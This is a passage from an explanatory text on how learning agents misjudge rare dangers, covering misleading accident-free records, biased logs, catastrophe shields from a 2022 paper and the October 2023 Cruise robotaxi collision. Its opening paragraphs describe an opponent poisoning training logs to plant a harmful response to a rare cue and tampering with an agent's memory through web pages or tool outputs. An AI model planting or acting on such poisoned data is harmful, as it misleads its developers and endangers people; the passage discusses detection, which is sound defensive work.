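An opponent may also be able to change what a system learns from. Someone who can add runs to a training log can make a useless action appear to lead to reward, or make a harmful action appear to be the right response to a rare cue. An agent that keeps written notes is open to similar interference if other people can write to its memory or control the web pages and tool outputs it takes notes on.

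Ordinary performance tests are poor at detecting this kind of tampering. If the test runs lack the planted cue, the policy behaves normally, and if they come from the same altered log, the false association improves its predictions. Records of where each run or note came from can narrow the search. A developer can then remove the suspect material and compare the agent's behaviour, as the island experiment did with one agent's false note about placing blocks. This takes fairly little work for written notes, but a trained network usually needs retraining. The developer also needs some idea of what to remove, and a planted note may look just like an honest mistake. *Lessons from Luck* showed that testing whether an agent obeys planted orders isn't enough.

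### What a clean record proves

No opponent is needed for a dangerous act to look harmless. Suppose a delivery robot can save time by cutting across a loading bay, and one crossing in 1,000 ends in a collision. The probability of 100 crossings without a collision is

0.999^100 = 0.905

or about 90%. If each crossing earns 1 point and a collision costs 10,000, the true average is 1 − 10 = −9 points per crossing. In nine out of ten such records, though, the average is exactly +1.

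A tester can calculate how little this record proves. Suppose the tester initially thinks that the crossing is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have this risk of 1 in 1,000. After 100 crossings without a collision, the probability that it is risky falls only from 50% to

0.905 / (1 + 0.905) = 47.5%

After 1,000 crossings it is still 27%. It takes about 3,000 crossings without a collision to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level.

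The same arithmetic can make a useless precaution look effective. If the robot beeps before each crossing and the beep has no effect, there is still a 90% chance that 100 crossings will pass without a collision. A learner could easily credit the beep for the lack of collisions, much as the rodents kept jumping a barrier after the shocks had stopped.

Comparing two routes takes even more data because accidents are rare. Suppose the loading bay has one collision per 1,000 trips and a longer route has one per 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an operator would need about 47,000 trips on each route, with about 70 collisions in total. Collecting this data through random exploration would mean deliberately accepting injuries or property damage.

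Learning from existing logs avoids that harm, but the logs have their own bias. If experienced drivers cross the bay only when it is empty, their records will make crossing look safer than it would be for a robot that crosses at any time. This is confounding by indication in reverse, because the drivers take the risk when conditions are good. The logs may also contain no examples of crossing in bad conditions.

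When an accident finally happens, the learner may overreact. The two-action program from earlier, which moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, would lower the value of crossing from 1 to −999 after one collision. In an extreme case of the hot stove effect, it would then stop crossing, even if a one-off fault, since repaired, had caused the collision.

A simulator can supply much of the missing data, but engineers have few real accidents to check its model of the dangerous event against.

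### Which action caused the accident?

Even after a real accident, the learner has to work out which action to avoid. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) studies agents that should never repeat a catastrophic mistake. They use a shield, a filter between the policy and its actions, which stores each state-action pair that led to catastrophe. If the policy later reaches a stored state, the shield blocks the action paired with it and the policy chooses among the others.

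The last action before an accident may have had nothing to do with it. For example, a robot that turns onto an icy ramp might slide for five steps and hit a wall whether it steers left or right at each step. If the shield blocks the last steering action, the robot will steer the other way next time and hit the wall again. If the learner could rule out only one action after each crash, it would need ten crashes to rule out both steering actions at all five steps, and an eleventh to identify the turn onto the ramp. Shperberg and colleagues make the same point with a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is unsafe, so the mistake is entering the chain.

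If an action causes an accident only occasionally, one accident isn't enough to show whether the action contributed to it. Suppose another vehicle hits the robot while it waits at a crossing. A shield that blocks whichever action came just before an accident would forbid waiting there, and the robot might then drive into traffic. The policy could never correct the error by trying the action again, because the shield would block it.

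Shperberg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent receives a correct label whenever it takes a catastrophic action. They suggest that in practice these labels could come from a simulator that works backwards through a run to find the point after which the accident was unavoidable, or from human experts who investigate, as they do after plane crashes.

With correct labels, the method worked well in a small grid world where some squares occasionally contained lava. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. It could not see the lava, but it received a code that identified the current arrangement or, if the arrangement was very rare, grouped it with other very rare ones. PPO with a shield learned the best route and never repeated a mistake, while PPO without one usually learned to stay still, as did two cautious versions of another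 method. Ten agents sharing a shield found the best policy about ten times as fast as agents with separate shields.

These results show that remembering a mistake is valuable once someone has identified it. The table of mistakes works only if the agent can return to exactly the same state, which a car on a real road never does. A learned shield could generalise to similar states, but it could also forbid safe actions or allow a known mistake again.

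### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A robotaxi collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much depends on identifying what has just happened. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, reported that the taxi moved about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again.

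Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a November 2023 recall report that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore ordered the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

The software misidentified the kind of collision that had produced its sensor readings. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, so the second movement followed from that error. Nothing in the official account indicates that the system had learned to pull over because doing so had usually come before a good outcome, so the account does not establish a learned confusion of sequence and cause.

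The two kinds of error could still be related. If some sensor pattern nearly always accompanied a side impact in the collision classifier's training data, the classifier might have relied on that pattern when a person was under the car. To establish this, investigators would need the training data and a test that changed the pattern but not the type of collision. An accident report that describes only the order of events can't provide that evidence.
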